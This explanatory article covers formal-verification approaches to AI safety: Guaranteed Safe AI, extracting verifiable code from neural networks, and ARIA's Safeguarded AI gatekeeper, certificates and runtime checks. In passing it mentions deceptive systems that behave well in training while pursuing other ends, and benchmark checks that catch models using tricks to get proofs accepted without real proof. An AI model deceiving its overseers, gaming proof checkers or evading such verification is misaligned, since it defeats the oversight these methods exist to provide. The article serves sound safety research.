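# Extracting code from neural networks in the Guaranteed Safe AI framework and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

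## The Guaranteed Safe AI framework and what it says about turning networks into code

Guaranteed Safe AI (GS AI) is a family of approaches to AI safety that aim to equip an AI system with a mathematical guarantee, typically a bound on the probability that it causes harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. Several of its seventeen authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, already had their own research agendas. The paper defines what these agendas have in common and leaves them a lot of room to differ. They include Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for provably safe systems and the work of David "davidad" Dalrymple, whose ideas grew into Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the British public research agency ARIA.

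One way to get a guarantee about a neural network is to work out what algorithm it has learned, rewrite that algorithm as an ordinary program, prove properties of the program, and use it in place of the network. It is not obvious how far GS AI and ARIA's programme depend on this approach, partly because the 2024 paper discusses it in three places and gives it a different role each time.

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process tunes until the outputs are good, and nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions, whether a network or a program implements that rule. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a precise requirement in every case the assumptions allow, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global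 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda that came out of an international conference, describes formal verification as "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", so the guarantee can fail if the assumptions are false. Mechanistic interpretability is research that examines a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out how it computes its answers.

### The definition and its three parts

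Dalrymple and colleagues name power grids among the possible applications. Suppose an operator trains a network to run a regional grid. Every few seconds, the network reads the demand, the output of each generator and the load on each line, then issues commands such as raising a generator's output or opening a breaker. The network's policy is the mapping from these readings to commands.

GS AI adds three things to this controller. The world model is a mathematical description of how the controller's commands affect its surroundings, so here it would cover power flows, equipment failures, weather and perhaps the engineers in the control room. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, for instance that no hospital loses power for more than ten minutes. The verifier establishes how far the controller meets the specification relative to the world model,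 and it backs up the result with evidence that other people can audit. Ideally that evidence is a proof certificate, which a small trusted program can check however hard it was to find. (This means that a powerful and untrusted AI could do the searching.)

In plain words, Definition 3.1 of the paper counts a system as GS AI if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together. One common form of such a guarantee is easy to write down. With π for the policy, W for the world model, φ for the specification and ε for some small number, the verifier has to establish that

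Pr(φ fails | π acts in W) ≤ ε.

The world model has to allow for two sorts of uncertainty. Some things, such as tomorrow's wind, have known probabilities, while others, such as which line a storm will bring down, are known to be possible but may have no defensible probability. In the second case W becomes a set of world models, and the inequality has to hold for all of them.

The definition constrains the guarantee but not the form of π. The inequality is the same whether π stands for a billion weights or two pages of Python.

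### Why a specification about harm needs a world model

Some requirements, which Dalrymple and colleagues call input-output specifications, concern only what goes into the controller and what comes out. An example is "Never command both breakers at a substation to open at once." To prove that the controller meets this requirement, a verifier needs the policy and the range of possible readings, but not a model of how the grid responds.

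The hospital requirement is different, because whether a command leaves a hospital without power depends on which lines are already down, how the load shifts when a breaker opens, and whether the backup generator starts. The requirement relates inputs to outcomes, so stating it for a verifier takes some mathematical account of how commands lead to outcomes. Requirements about preventing harm are nearly always of this kind, which is why the world model is a core component of GS AI.

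The world model needs only enough detail for the specification, so a model for the hospital requirement can leave out electricity prices. The verifier can use a world model separate from the controller, whether or not the trained network contains an internal model of the grid that researchers can extract.

The proof covers a model of the grid, which may differ from the real grid. If ice brings down lines in a way that W leaves out, the operator cannot rely on ε. Proofs about aircraft controllers and cryptographic protocols also rest on assumptions, and engineers still find them useful. To reduce the risk from a wrong model, the operator can monitor the grid for departures from it and hand control to a simple fallback when one occurs. Some risk remains, because the monitor has to detect the departure in time and the fallback has to be safe in conditions that nobody modelled.

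### The ladders

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each of the three components by rigour instead of requiring a single standard, and the lower levels are quite undemanding.

World models run from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 there is no explicit world model. At level 1 the world model is a trained black-box simulator, which for the grid would mean a second neural network that predicts what the lines and generators will do next. At level 3 it is a probabilistic causal model, which specifies what causes what and how likely it is, and human experts must have audited it in full. At level 4 it must be formally proven to be a sound abstraction of physical law.

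Specifications range from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in every context. Nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. Specifications between these two levels can contain neural components. For example, a grid operator might want to rule out "dangerous crowding at a railway station during an outage", and a trained classifier may be the only workable way to define dangerous crowding. People can write specifications by hand, or a learning algorithm or another AI system can produce them. A specification can simply forbid things, such as communicating outside certain channels or copying the system to another computer, without scoring outcomes as a reward function does.

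The specification is hard to get right because it can forbid too little or too much. If the operator leaves out a kind of harm, a system proven to meet the specification can still cause that harm. When the specification forbids too much, the only provably safe policy may be to do nothing, which is itself unsafe on a power grid.

The verifier ladder is the longest, running from 0 to 10, and it matters most for extraction. Level 0 gives no guarantee. The next levels use various kinds of testing, which can be very informative but cannot rule out a failure that the testers never triggered. Strong guarantees need levels 8 to 10, where the verifier produces a proof or a sound bound (one that is never too optimistic). For example, a sound bound might show that the chance of a long hospital outage is below one in a million per year when the true chance is far lower.

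A high level on one scale does not make up for a low level on another. Even a flawless level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator may not hold in the real world, because the simulator might be wrong.

The framework allows neural networks in the controller, the world model and parts of the specification. Removing them would make verification easier, because its highest levels are hard to reach when the proof is about a large network.

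### Three things called distillation

The usual word for turning a network into code is "distillation", but most people in machine learning use that word for something else.

Distillation into code means recovering the algorithm that a trained network has learned and rewriting it as an ordinary program. If it worked on the grid controller, the operator would have source code that an engineer could read and a proof tool could analyse.

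In network-to-network distillation, developers train one neural network to imitate another, usually larger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that AI companies routinely do this with their own models to offer customers smaller and cheaper versions. The grid operator could use it to fit the controller onto weaker hardware, but the smaller network would be about as opaque as the original.

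Distillation has been in the news in the sense of training a model on a competitor's outputs. This is also network-to-network distillation, but without the consent of the imitated model's owner. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a joint advisory (September 2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations against six companies, while describing distillation itself as a legitimate and useful technique. This kind of distillation doesn't help with formal proof, because the copy is also a neural network and is hard to verify for the same reasons as the original.

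These meanings are easy to mix up because a single document can use both. *The Singapore Consensus* uses "distillation" for copying one model into another in its discussion of robustness, and a few pages later it uses "distilling" for producing formally verified code.

### What the 2024 paper says about extraction

The broadest of the three statements is in section 3.1, next to the definition. Dalrymple and colleagues call their framework "agnostic" about how the core AI system was made and add that a guarantee can hold even if that system stays "uninterpretable".

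It is possible to prove things about a network without knowing what its individual units are for. Suppose one unit in the grid controller computes max(0, 2x − y), where x and y are readings that always lie between 0 and 1. Then 2x − y lies between −1 and 2, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 2, whatever x and y represent. A proof tool can repeat this calculation layer by layer until it has a guaranteed range for every command the controller could issue. The verifier can then feed those ranges into the world model to work out what the grid might do.

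This is also the basis for the hope that GS AI could deal with a deceptive system, one that behaves well in training while pursuing some other end. The bound covers every command the policy could issue in the modelled world, including commands it has never issued in testing, so the argument does not depend on the policy's motives.

However, this method overestimates the ranges. If two quantities always rise and fall together, their difference may hardly vary, but the method treats them as independent and assigns the difference a wide range. These overestimates compound, and after many layers the final range can be so wide that it rules out nothing. More sophisticated methods track such relationships but require more computation. Section 3.1 therefore describes what the framework permits, but does not show that a verifier can reach level 8 on a large network in practice.

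In Section 3.4, on verifiers, Dalrymple and colleagues describe replacing neural networks with verified software as a "complementary" approach, and they mention two sources for the software. One is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a given requirement. The other is automated interpretability, for which they cite *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud et al., 2024), which presents a method for turning simple learned algorithms into Python code. Programs have variables, branches and loops, and verification researchers have decades of experience in proving things about those. On this view, extraction makes the verifier's job easier, but the definition of GS AI doesn't depend on it. If extraction fails, the verifier still has the harder job to do.

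Section 5, on alternatives to GS AI, seems at first to contradict this. It discusses extracting a policy from a network and proving properties of the extracted policy, and states that this "differs from GS AI" because it involves no separate world model.

Sections 3.4 and 5 describe two different uses of the same technique, so they do not contradict each other. Suppose extraction succeeds on the grid controller and yields 500 lines of Python. One engineer proves that, for all possible readings, the program never commands both breakers at a substation to open at once. This is the case in section 5. The proof may be valuable, but it covers only the program's inputs and outputs, not the grid. A second engineer combines the same code with a world model of the grid and proves that the chance of a long hospital outage is below ε. This is the case in section 3.4, and it is GS AI in the full sense.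 Whether a system falls within the framework therefore depends on whether the proof uses a world model and a specification stated in terms of it, and extraction alone does not settle that.

For some tasks, a proof doesn't need a model of the outside world. If a network has learned to sort a list, proving that the output is the same list in order covers everything anyone wants from it. With a power grid, most of what people care about is the effect of the controller's outputs on the outside world.

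Extracting the world model along with the policy, instead of building it separately, could also hide the controller's failures. A controller that never learned about ice on power lines might have an internal model that doesn't include ice. A proof relative to that model would succeed but miss the failure the controller is prone to.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* first appeared on 10 May 2024. Its third and latest version, dated 8 July 2024, still contains all three passages.

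Later writing has somewhat blurred the relationship between extraction and world models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Dalrymple and colleagues in a short list of research programmes for "guaranteed safety by design". The list puts distilling learned algorithms into verified code first, followed by world models with formal guarantees and then building systems up from small verified components. This makes extraction and world models look like alternative ways to get a guarantee, but in the 2024 paper any guarantee about outcomes needs a world model, whether or not code is extracted.

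The same document also describes distilling only "subsets" of what a system has learned. It gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket-steering algorithm they had discovered, but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother. It allows for guarantees that apply to only some modules of a system. For the grid, verified code might set the generators while a neural network still processes the satellite images used to forecast demand. The proof would then have to treat the network's output as uncertain.

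## The case for extracting code from trained networks

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that developers keep training neural networks but turn what the networks learn into ordinary code, and deploy only software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Tegmark and Omohundro later co-wrote the 2024 paper.

### Learning with networks, deploying code

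The plan starts from the claim that neural networks are so useful because their output changes smoothly as their weights change, which lets the training process calculate which small adjustments would reduce the error. By contrast, changing one character of a Python program usually breaks it, so a search for a good program has to try an astronomical number of candidates.

This advantage applies only to learning. Once training ends, the network is just one way of running a computation, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect conventional software on the same chips to run about as efficiently. If they are right, replacing the network with equivalent code sacrifices little or no performance, and proof tools work much better on code than on networks. Because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily, they expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural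 networks, a view they call controversial.

An AI would write the code and the proof, and both might be too long for anyone to read. Tegmark and Omohundro's approach, like GS AI's proof certificates, relies on the fact that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to confirm that each step of the finished proof follows from earlier ones by an allowed rule. A checker for the proof language MetaMath takes about 300 lines of Python, which a person can read. People then need to control only the checker and the specification.

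They also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a capable adversary may find. A real computer has finitely many states, so any property that holds in every case can be proved by checking each case, though the proof may be very long. This is equally true of a computer running a neural network, so the argument supports demanding proofs but doesn't favour extracted code over networks. The case for extraction rests on the more practical claim that proofs about ordinary code are easier to find.

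### Binary addition, from network to proof

Tegmark (2023) gave a small demonstration in *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk that December. He and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent neural network to add binary numbers. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and passes a hidden state, a short list of numbers, from each step to the next. An automated tool then produced a Python program from the trained network. Finally, they used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, to prove that the program adds correctly.

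The extracted program uses the method that children learn at school, working from the right and carrying when necessary. In each column it looks at two input bits and the carry. The output bit is 1 if an odd number of these three are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are. The program only has to remember the carry between columns, so it amounts to a machine with two states. Here it adds 011 and 001, which are 3 and 1 in binary:

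| Column | Input bits | Carry in | Total | Output bit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Twos | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Fours | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the output bits give 100, which is 4.

Tegmark told his audience that the proof covered "any numbers whatsoever". The Dafny proof in *Opening the AI black box*, which came out two months later, covers only ten-bit numbers, and the researchers had to annotate the program by hand before Dafny could verify it. There are about a million pairs of ten-bit numbers, so a computer could have tested them all.

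A proof for numbers of any length is not hard, though, and it shows why code is convenient to reason about. After i columns, let S and T be the numbers that the input bits have formed so far, Y the number that the output bits have formed, and c the carry. The claim is that

S + T = Y + 2ⁱc.

The equation holds at the start, when everything is zero. The next column's input bits, s and t, add 2ⁱ(s + t) to the left side. The program's two rules ensure that s + t + c = y + 2c′, where y is the new output bit and c′ is the new carry. The right side therefore becomes (Y + 2ⁱy) + 2ⁱ⁺¹c′, so the equation still holds after the next column. This proves the program correct for numbers far longer than any in the training data, which testing could not do.

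### From small recurrent networks to transformers

*Opening the AI black box* describes a tool called MIPS, short for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis. MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that performs the task perfectly, then rewrites the weights in a simpler form that computes the same function. Next it looks for structure in the hidden states. For binary addition, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit.

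When a task involves whole numbers, the hidden states often lie on a regular grid, and a component called an integer autoencoder recovers the grid's spacing. Given the points 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, it would find that every gap is a multiple of 1.5 and relabel the points 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS can then treat the network as a finite state machine, with a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Symbolic regression turns the table into code by searching for the simplest formula that fits the data.

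MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, writing programs from examples, solved 30 but failed 13 of those that MIPS solved, though this comparison is now dated. The benchmark included only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so all 30 of MIPS's failures occurred in extraction rather than training. It succeeded on binary addition but failed on addition in bases 3 to 7. On some tasks, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the extracted table. On others, the network used continuous quantities and had no clean set of discrete states. The successful programs are about ten to twenty lines long.

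Modern language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to select which earlier parts of a text to draw on. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) extended MIPS's approach to transformers by changing the architecture. In its Discrete Transformer, training gradually pushes each attention head towards copying a single number from a single position, and each arithmetic unit typically takes only two inputs. The resulting Python programs, again about 20 lines long in the published examples, matched MIPS on most shared tasks and also handled continuous ones such as a damped oscillator. On binary addition, however, the extracted program was 99% accurate, so no sound proof tool would certify that it always adds correctly.

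Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, worked with small transformers of a standard design. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The researchers proved that, under an assumption about how the network rescales its internal values, an equivalent RASP program always exists. It can be enormous, because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, it had 16,201,616 lines. After the researchers pruned the parts that hardly affected the output, three lines remained, which count the characters and pick the commonest. (One line can contain a whole table of numbers, so the line count understates the program's size.)

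Whether extraction worked depended on what the network had learned, since a network that relies on a collection of rules of thumb may have no short program to find. Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs up to about 50 symbols long and tested them on up to 150. On the algorithmic tasks, they could extract programs from the networks that handled the longer inputs but not from the others. In a second set of tasks, on formal languages, they succeeded for 9 of the 14 languages where the network had generalised.

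An extraction counted as successful if the program matched the network on at least 90% of inputs. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan discards the network and runs the program, so a proof about the program applies to the deployed code even if the match is imperfect, though the mismatch may make the system less capable. If an operator instead kept the network and relied on that proof, the mismatch would be a serious weakness, because the proof would not cover the cases where the program and network differ.

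Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied, though they think the model may contain small programs for particular tasks. So far, work on real language models has replaced only parts of them. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) used a language model to write fewer than 1,000 Python programs that imitate attention heads in GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average. The rest of the network stayed the same, so a proof tool would still have to handle a large neural network.

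In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), an AI model directly chose the weights of a network that plays the video game Breakout, without any training. Other AI agents then translated the network into Python by studying its weights, without being able to run it. Code from one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, matched the network in every game state. Recovering a strategy that an AI deliberately wrote into the weights is probably much easier than working out what training has produced. The AI model set only 4% of the network's weights, whereas a network trained on the game used nearly all of its weights.

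All these programs are tiny compared with one that could control a regional power grid. Tegmark and Omohundro expect large verification problems to split into small ones. If a proof of length 2n splits into two separate proofs of length n, the search shrinks from roughly 2²ⁿ candidates to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ, or from about a trillion to two million when n = 20. They also point to seL4, a human-written operating system kernel that was verified with enormous effort, so size alone does not rule out verified software. Extraction, though, also requires the learned algorithm to split into parts that can be understood separately, and ordinary training does not ensure this.

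### Neurons that people can read

Zhang and colleagues identify superposition as a major obstacle to extracting code from ordinary transformers. In superposition, a network spreads each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several unrelated concepts. Two findings from late 2026 suggest that this is less of a problem than most researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

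If this holds for other models, tools that read weights could start from individual neurons, but most of the work of extraction would remain. Suppose a neuron in the grid controller responds to heavy load on a particular power line. To write the equivalent code, an engineer needs to know exactly how strongly it responds at each load, and how its output combines with that of thousands of other neurons to produce a command. A neuron with one main function may also have minor effects. People can ignore these if they only want a general understanding of the network, but a proof has to cover the rare inputs where a minor effect changes the command.

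### Asking the model to write the code

Tegmark and Omohundro described two ways to get code from a neural network. The network can write the code itself, or a second AI can study the network's weights and extract the algorithm. In his 2023 talk, Tegmark presented extraction as an option for when a system isn't capable enough to write the code directly.

Two years later, in a talk also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) described only the first, in which the trained model writes out what it has learned as formally verified code and nobody needs to read its weights. Tegmark told the audience that if Yoshua Bengio invented an algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put Bengio in the rocket to steer.

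This change removes the dependence on mechanistic interpretability. The code doesn't have to work the way the network does, and the proof is equally valid if the model's account of its own workings is wrong. But the method can't extract skills that the model is unable to express as code, and there may be many of these, such as recognising faces. Reading the weights could in principle recover those skills.

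Tegmark calls producing code together with a proof "vericoding". He cited results from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which he co-authored. The paper tested nine language models on writing programs with proofs from formal specifications. The models usually had five attempts at each task and received the proof tool's error messages after each failure. Automatic checks rejected known tricks, such as inserting a command that makes the tool accept a claim without proof.

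| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the Verus proof tool | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Tegmark's talk gives the percentages in the middle column. They date from September 2025, and newer models would probably do better. On the easier task of proving that existing Dafny code is correct, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in just over a year, although the newer figure also pools several models. The tasks are small, with solutions typically under 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues found that the models had little trouble writing programs and struggled mainly with the proofs.

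These scores measure how well models write code to a given specification. Many of the tasks come from existing collections of programming problems, so a model may solve them with algorithms that appeared in its training data. A direct test of Tegmark's plan would start with a skill that a network has learned but no programmer knows how to write down, and measure how much of it the model could turn into verified code.

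Tegmark conjectures that the fraction of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He argued that cats can't code at all and people can code a modest fraction of what they know, so a system close to superintelligence should be very good at coding what it knows. If he is right, more capable systems would be easier to replace with safe code, contrary to the usual worry that control gets harder as capability grows. But cats and people are weak evidence for a trend, and the fraction could shrink if a system's unstated skills grow faster than those it can express.

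In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro drew a more worrying conclusion from the same comparison. They wrote that because only humans are fairly good at converting their own knowledge into code, a system may need human-level general intelligence to do it, and some researchers think that would be too late. Even if the conjecture is true, developers would still have to build the powerful network and run it without a proof of its safety to get the verified code that replaces it.

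### Stored facts and specifications

In the 2023 talk, Tegmark predicted that the vast majority of a large language model's trillion or so parameters would store facts, and only a small part would hold algorithms. He sees this as an opportunity to separate the algorithms from the facts and prove things about the algorithms alone. The facts seem harder to extract as code, because a large body of facts does not reduce to a short program.

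Some properties of extracted code could be proved without checking the facts it relies on. A grid controller might look up the capacity of each power line in a large table, and an engineer could prove that the controller never commands both breakers at a substation to open at once, whatever the table contains. The proof wouldn't show that the capacities are right. It is also unclear how much of a language model could be separated into facts and compact algorithms. Recognising sarcasm, for example, doesn't seem to be either.

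Someone also has to write the specification. In the binary addition proof, the specification was Dafny's own addition operation, so the researchers already had a correct adder before they extracted one. Extraction is more useful when a correct answer is easy to define but hard to compute. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with problems that people can specify precisely, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark mentioned work on verifying the messaging app Signal.

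Many of the tasks where neural networks do best have no such specification. Nobody has formally defined what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so a proof tool has nothing to check a pedestrian detector against. Requirements about harm also need a world model, as the 2024 paper explains, and rewriting the controller as code doesn't supply one.

Even small specifications can be wrong. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding solutions and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. In those cases the proof was valid but proved something other than what the task's author had intended. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of specifications and AI to help them find the properties they have left out.

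## ARIA's programme and the networks it leaves in place

Safeguarded AI also keeps people in charge of the specification and leaves the search for proofs to AI. Its original plan, however, was to prove properties of neural networks and then deploy those networks, without rewriting them as ordinary code. Dalrymple (2024), the programme's first director, set out this plan in *Safeguarded AI*, a founding document that ARIA calls a programme thesis.

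### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple called the workflow a gatekeeper because an AI system goes into use only after a checker accepts a proof that it is safe enough. AI does most of the work, in three roles, and each role starts from a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time).

AI assistants help experts write the world model and the safety specification. For the power grid, one assistant might pull line capacities from spreadsheets while another suggests equations from scientific papers. People have to audit every change, much as programmers review each other's code, because all the later proofs assume the world model is true. Dalrymple limited these assistants to roughly human level.

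Another AI searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification. This AI can be far more capable than people, because a formally verified program checks its proof.

The third role is a training process, which adapts a frontier model into the controller and keeps adjusting it until the proof search succeeds.

A sample specification in the thesis requires a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To evaluate this, the verifier has to compare two runs of the world model under the same circumstances, one with the controller acting and one without. A hospital outage counts against the controller if the controller caused it by opening the wrong breaker, but not if a storm would have cut off the hospital anyway.

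A controller that never does anything passes automatically, because the two runs are then identical. The gatekeeper design therefore also allows for a specification of good performance.

### What happens to the network

In the formula for the sample specification, the variable AIController stands for the deployed system, which Dalrymple expected to be a neural network. He saw no theoretical difficulty in this, because neural networks are "semantically just continuous functions". He did mention practical difficulties, such as how to store very large networks and use the regular structure of their weights.

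The thesis lists "distillation" among ways to adapt a frontier model, along with pruning and low-rank decomposition. Pruning removes weights that have little effect. Low-rank decomposition replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A 1,000-by-1,000 table holds a million numbers, while a 1,000-by-10 table and a 10-by-1,000 table hold only 20,000 between them. All of these methods produce a smaller network, and Dalrymple described the intended result as "a neural network with high verifiability", so he meant distilling one network into another.

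Training can also make a network easier to verify. If the verifier finds conditions in which the grid controller would black out a hospital, developers can add those conditions to the training data and try again. They can also use the verifier during training to block actions it would reject, so the controller learns only from acceptable ones.

One optional goal in the thesis does involve turning a network into software. A proof is about a mathematical function, but a bug or rounding error could make the program that a computer runs behave differently from that function. Dalrymple proposed a tool that would compile a verified network into an executable file, with high assurance that the file computes exactly the function in the proof. The executable would still contain all the network's weights and be no easier to understand. It would also be produced after the proof, whereas Tegmark and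 Omohundro want to extract code to make the proof possible.

Neither this thesis nor the version that replaced it in 2026 mentions mechanistic interpretability. Dalrymple wanted people to be able to read and audit the world model and the specification, but he was content to use "black-box advanced AI systems" to look for proofs.

Dalrymple had a similar plan before he joined ARIA, which he published in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). *Gaia Network*, a proposal that builds on his work, summarises it as using AI close to human level to build a detailed simulation of the world, then training an AI and formally verifying it inside that simulation. In March 2024, Dalrymple added a note that the ARIA thesis had largely superseded the plan.

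### Reading equations out of a network

The thesis contains one partial exception. Dalrymple listed conjecturing mathematical models from data alone as one way AI could help build world models, and his example was a method that trains neural networks and then extracts a readable equation from one of them. *PDE-READ* (Stephany and Earls, 2021) presents this method, which is designed to discover partial differential equations. These equations describe how quantities such as temperature change over time and space.

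Suppose engineers have noisy temperature readings from scattered points along a metal bar and don't know the law governing the temperature. PDE-READ trains two networks, U and N, together. U learns the temperature u at every place and time. N takes u and its spatial derivatives (how steeply the temperature changes along the bar, how quickly that slope changes, and so on) and learns to predict how fast the temperature at that point is changing over time. Training penalises U for departing from the readings, and both networks when N's prediction doesn't match the rate of change in U. Because U has to obey a single law everywhere, it can't simply memorise the noise.

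After training, N contains the law, but in a form that nobody can read. Stephany and Earls therefore write down a library of candidate terms, such as u, u², the slope uₓ, the curvature uₓₓ and products of these, and find the weighted sum that best reproduces N's output. They then remove the least important term, fit the rest again, and repeat, which gives a series of shorter and shorter equations. For the metal bar, a good outcome would be the heat equation,

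uₜ = k uₓₓ,

where uₜ is the rate of change over time and k is a constant. The method recovered the correct equation in all six of the benchmark problems that Stephany and Earls tried, including some with noisy and limited data.

This is extraction, but it differs from what Tegmark and Omohundro propose. The extracted equation describes the world, so it would go into the world model, and the controller would remain a network. PDE-READ also uses only N's inputs and outputs, not its weights. The engineers could discard both networks afterwards and test the equation against new measurements, so it wouldn't matter much whether the equation matched N exactly.

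Because the networks learn from measurements of the world, the method also avoids copying the controller's blind spots into the world model. It can still miss whatever the measurements leave out, so if the data contain no ice storms, the equation won't account for them. The method also works only when the true law is a fairly short sum of the kinds of terms in the library, which is plausible for heat in a bar but much less so for the behaviour of engineers in a control room.

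### A certificate, worked through

To prove a bound such as 10⁻⁴ for a system that contains a network, the thesis relies on certificates. Dalrymple listed about eight kinds and wanted a common language for them. One of the simplest is a function V that assigns a number to every state of the system, a bit like a danger score. It has to meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
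- V is at most 10⁻⁴ in the starting state.
- Whatever the current state, the average value of V after the next step is no higher than its value now.

If all four hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 10⁻⁴. To see why, imagine running the system many times and freezing each run as soon as it becomes unsafe. The average of V across the runs starts at 10⁻⁴ or less and can never rise. Every frozen run contributes at least 1 to that average, and no run contributes less than zero, so the frozen runs can make up at most one in 10,000. In symbols, with Vₜ for the value at time t,

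Pr(unsafe by time t) ≤ average of Vₜ ≤ V₀ ≤ 10⁻⁴,

and this holds however large t is.

For example, suppose a fault on the grid has pushed the load on a power line to level 1, on a scale where 0 means the disturbance is over and 5 means the line fails. Each minute the controller responds, and the load goes up one level with probability 1/11 or down one level with probability 10/11. Let V be 0.0001 at level 1 and ten times larger at each higher level, so that it reaches 1 at level 5. At level 0, where the process stops, V is 0.00001.

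At level 3, V is 0.01. A minute later it is 0.1 with probability 1/11 or 0.001 with probability 10/11, so its expected value is still exactly 0.01. The same calculation works at levels 1, 2 and 4, so the certificate is valid and the chance that the line fails is at most 0.0001. A sound bound can be higher than the true chance, which here is about 0.00009.

The only fact about the network that this argument uses is the probability that the load goes up. An engineer would have to show that this probability is at most 1/11 whatever commands the network issues at each level, but wouldn't need to know how the network chooses them. The proof has to cover every combination of readings that could occur at each level, which gets hard for a large network.

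The guarantee also applies only to a single disturbance. With a bound of 10⁻⁴ per disturbance and 1,000 disturbances a year, the chance of at least one failure in a year could be as high as about 10%, so the operator would need a much smaller bound for each disturbance.

On a real grid the state consists of thousands of numbers, and nobody could write down a suitable V by hand. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the second version of the programme thesis, Nora Ammann writes that an explicit proof that a network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and suggests neural certificates instead. In this approach V is itself a neural network, which developers train until it meets the conditions. If the check fails, they add the state where it failed to the training data. The verifier has to analyse both the controller and the certificate, but it doesn't need to extract the algorithm from either.

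### Checking while the system runs

Even with certificates, it may be too hard to prove in advance that a network is safe in every state. The thesis offers the alternative of checking each action just before the system takes it.

When the neural network controlling the grid proposes to open a breaker, a fast verifier checks whether a backup controller could still very probably return the grid to safety afterwards. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, or if the verifier runs out of time, the backup takes over immediately. The previous check has already established that the backup can very probably return the grid to safety from that point. The backup can be far simpler than the network because it only has to be safe.

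With this arrangement, the main network can be as large and opaque as the operator likes, because the guarantee depends on the world model, the verifier and the backup. But a slow verifier or a weak backup would keep interrupting the network, and the operator would lose much of the benefit of using it.

Dalrymple later revised the thesis to relax the standard of proof as well. He was unsure whether AI could find full proofs of these bounds, so the revised version also accepts some methods whose estimates are guaranteed to approach the right answer only as computation grows without limit. Both alternatives address the difficulty of verification by changing what has to be proved, and both leave the network in place.

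### The change of direction

ARIA had set aside £18m for a single non-profit to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, including the training of verifiable controllers. It cancelled this part of the programme in November 2025, shortly before applications closed.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18m was meant to produce would soon "come online" by default, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. Dei Vilkinsons, whose company HASH works on the programme, gives a similar account in *Safeguarded AI* (2026). The original plan assumed that developers would have to fine-tune frontier models to make them suitable for verification before the programme's mathematical tools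 could be useful, and ARIA no longer believes this.

The money went to an open-source toolkit for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. ARIA then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks, although teams already at work could finish their projects. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, those applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface. That aim depended partly on developers not making high-risk AI openly available, but some had since done so.

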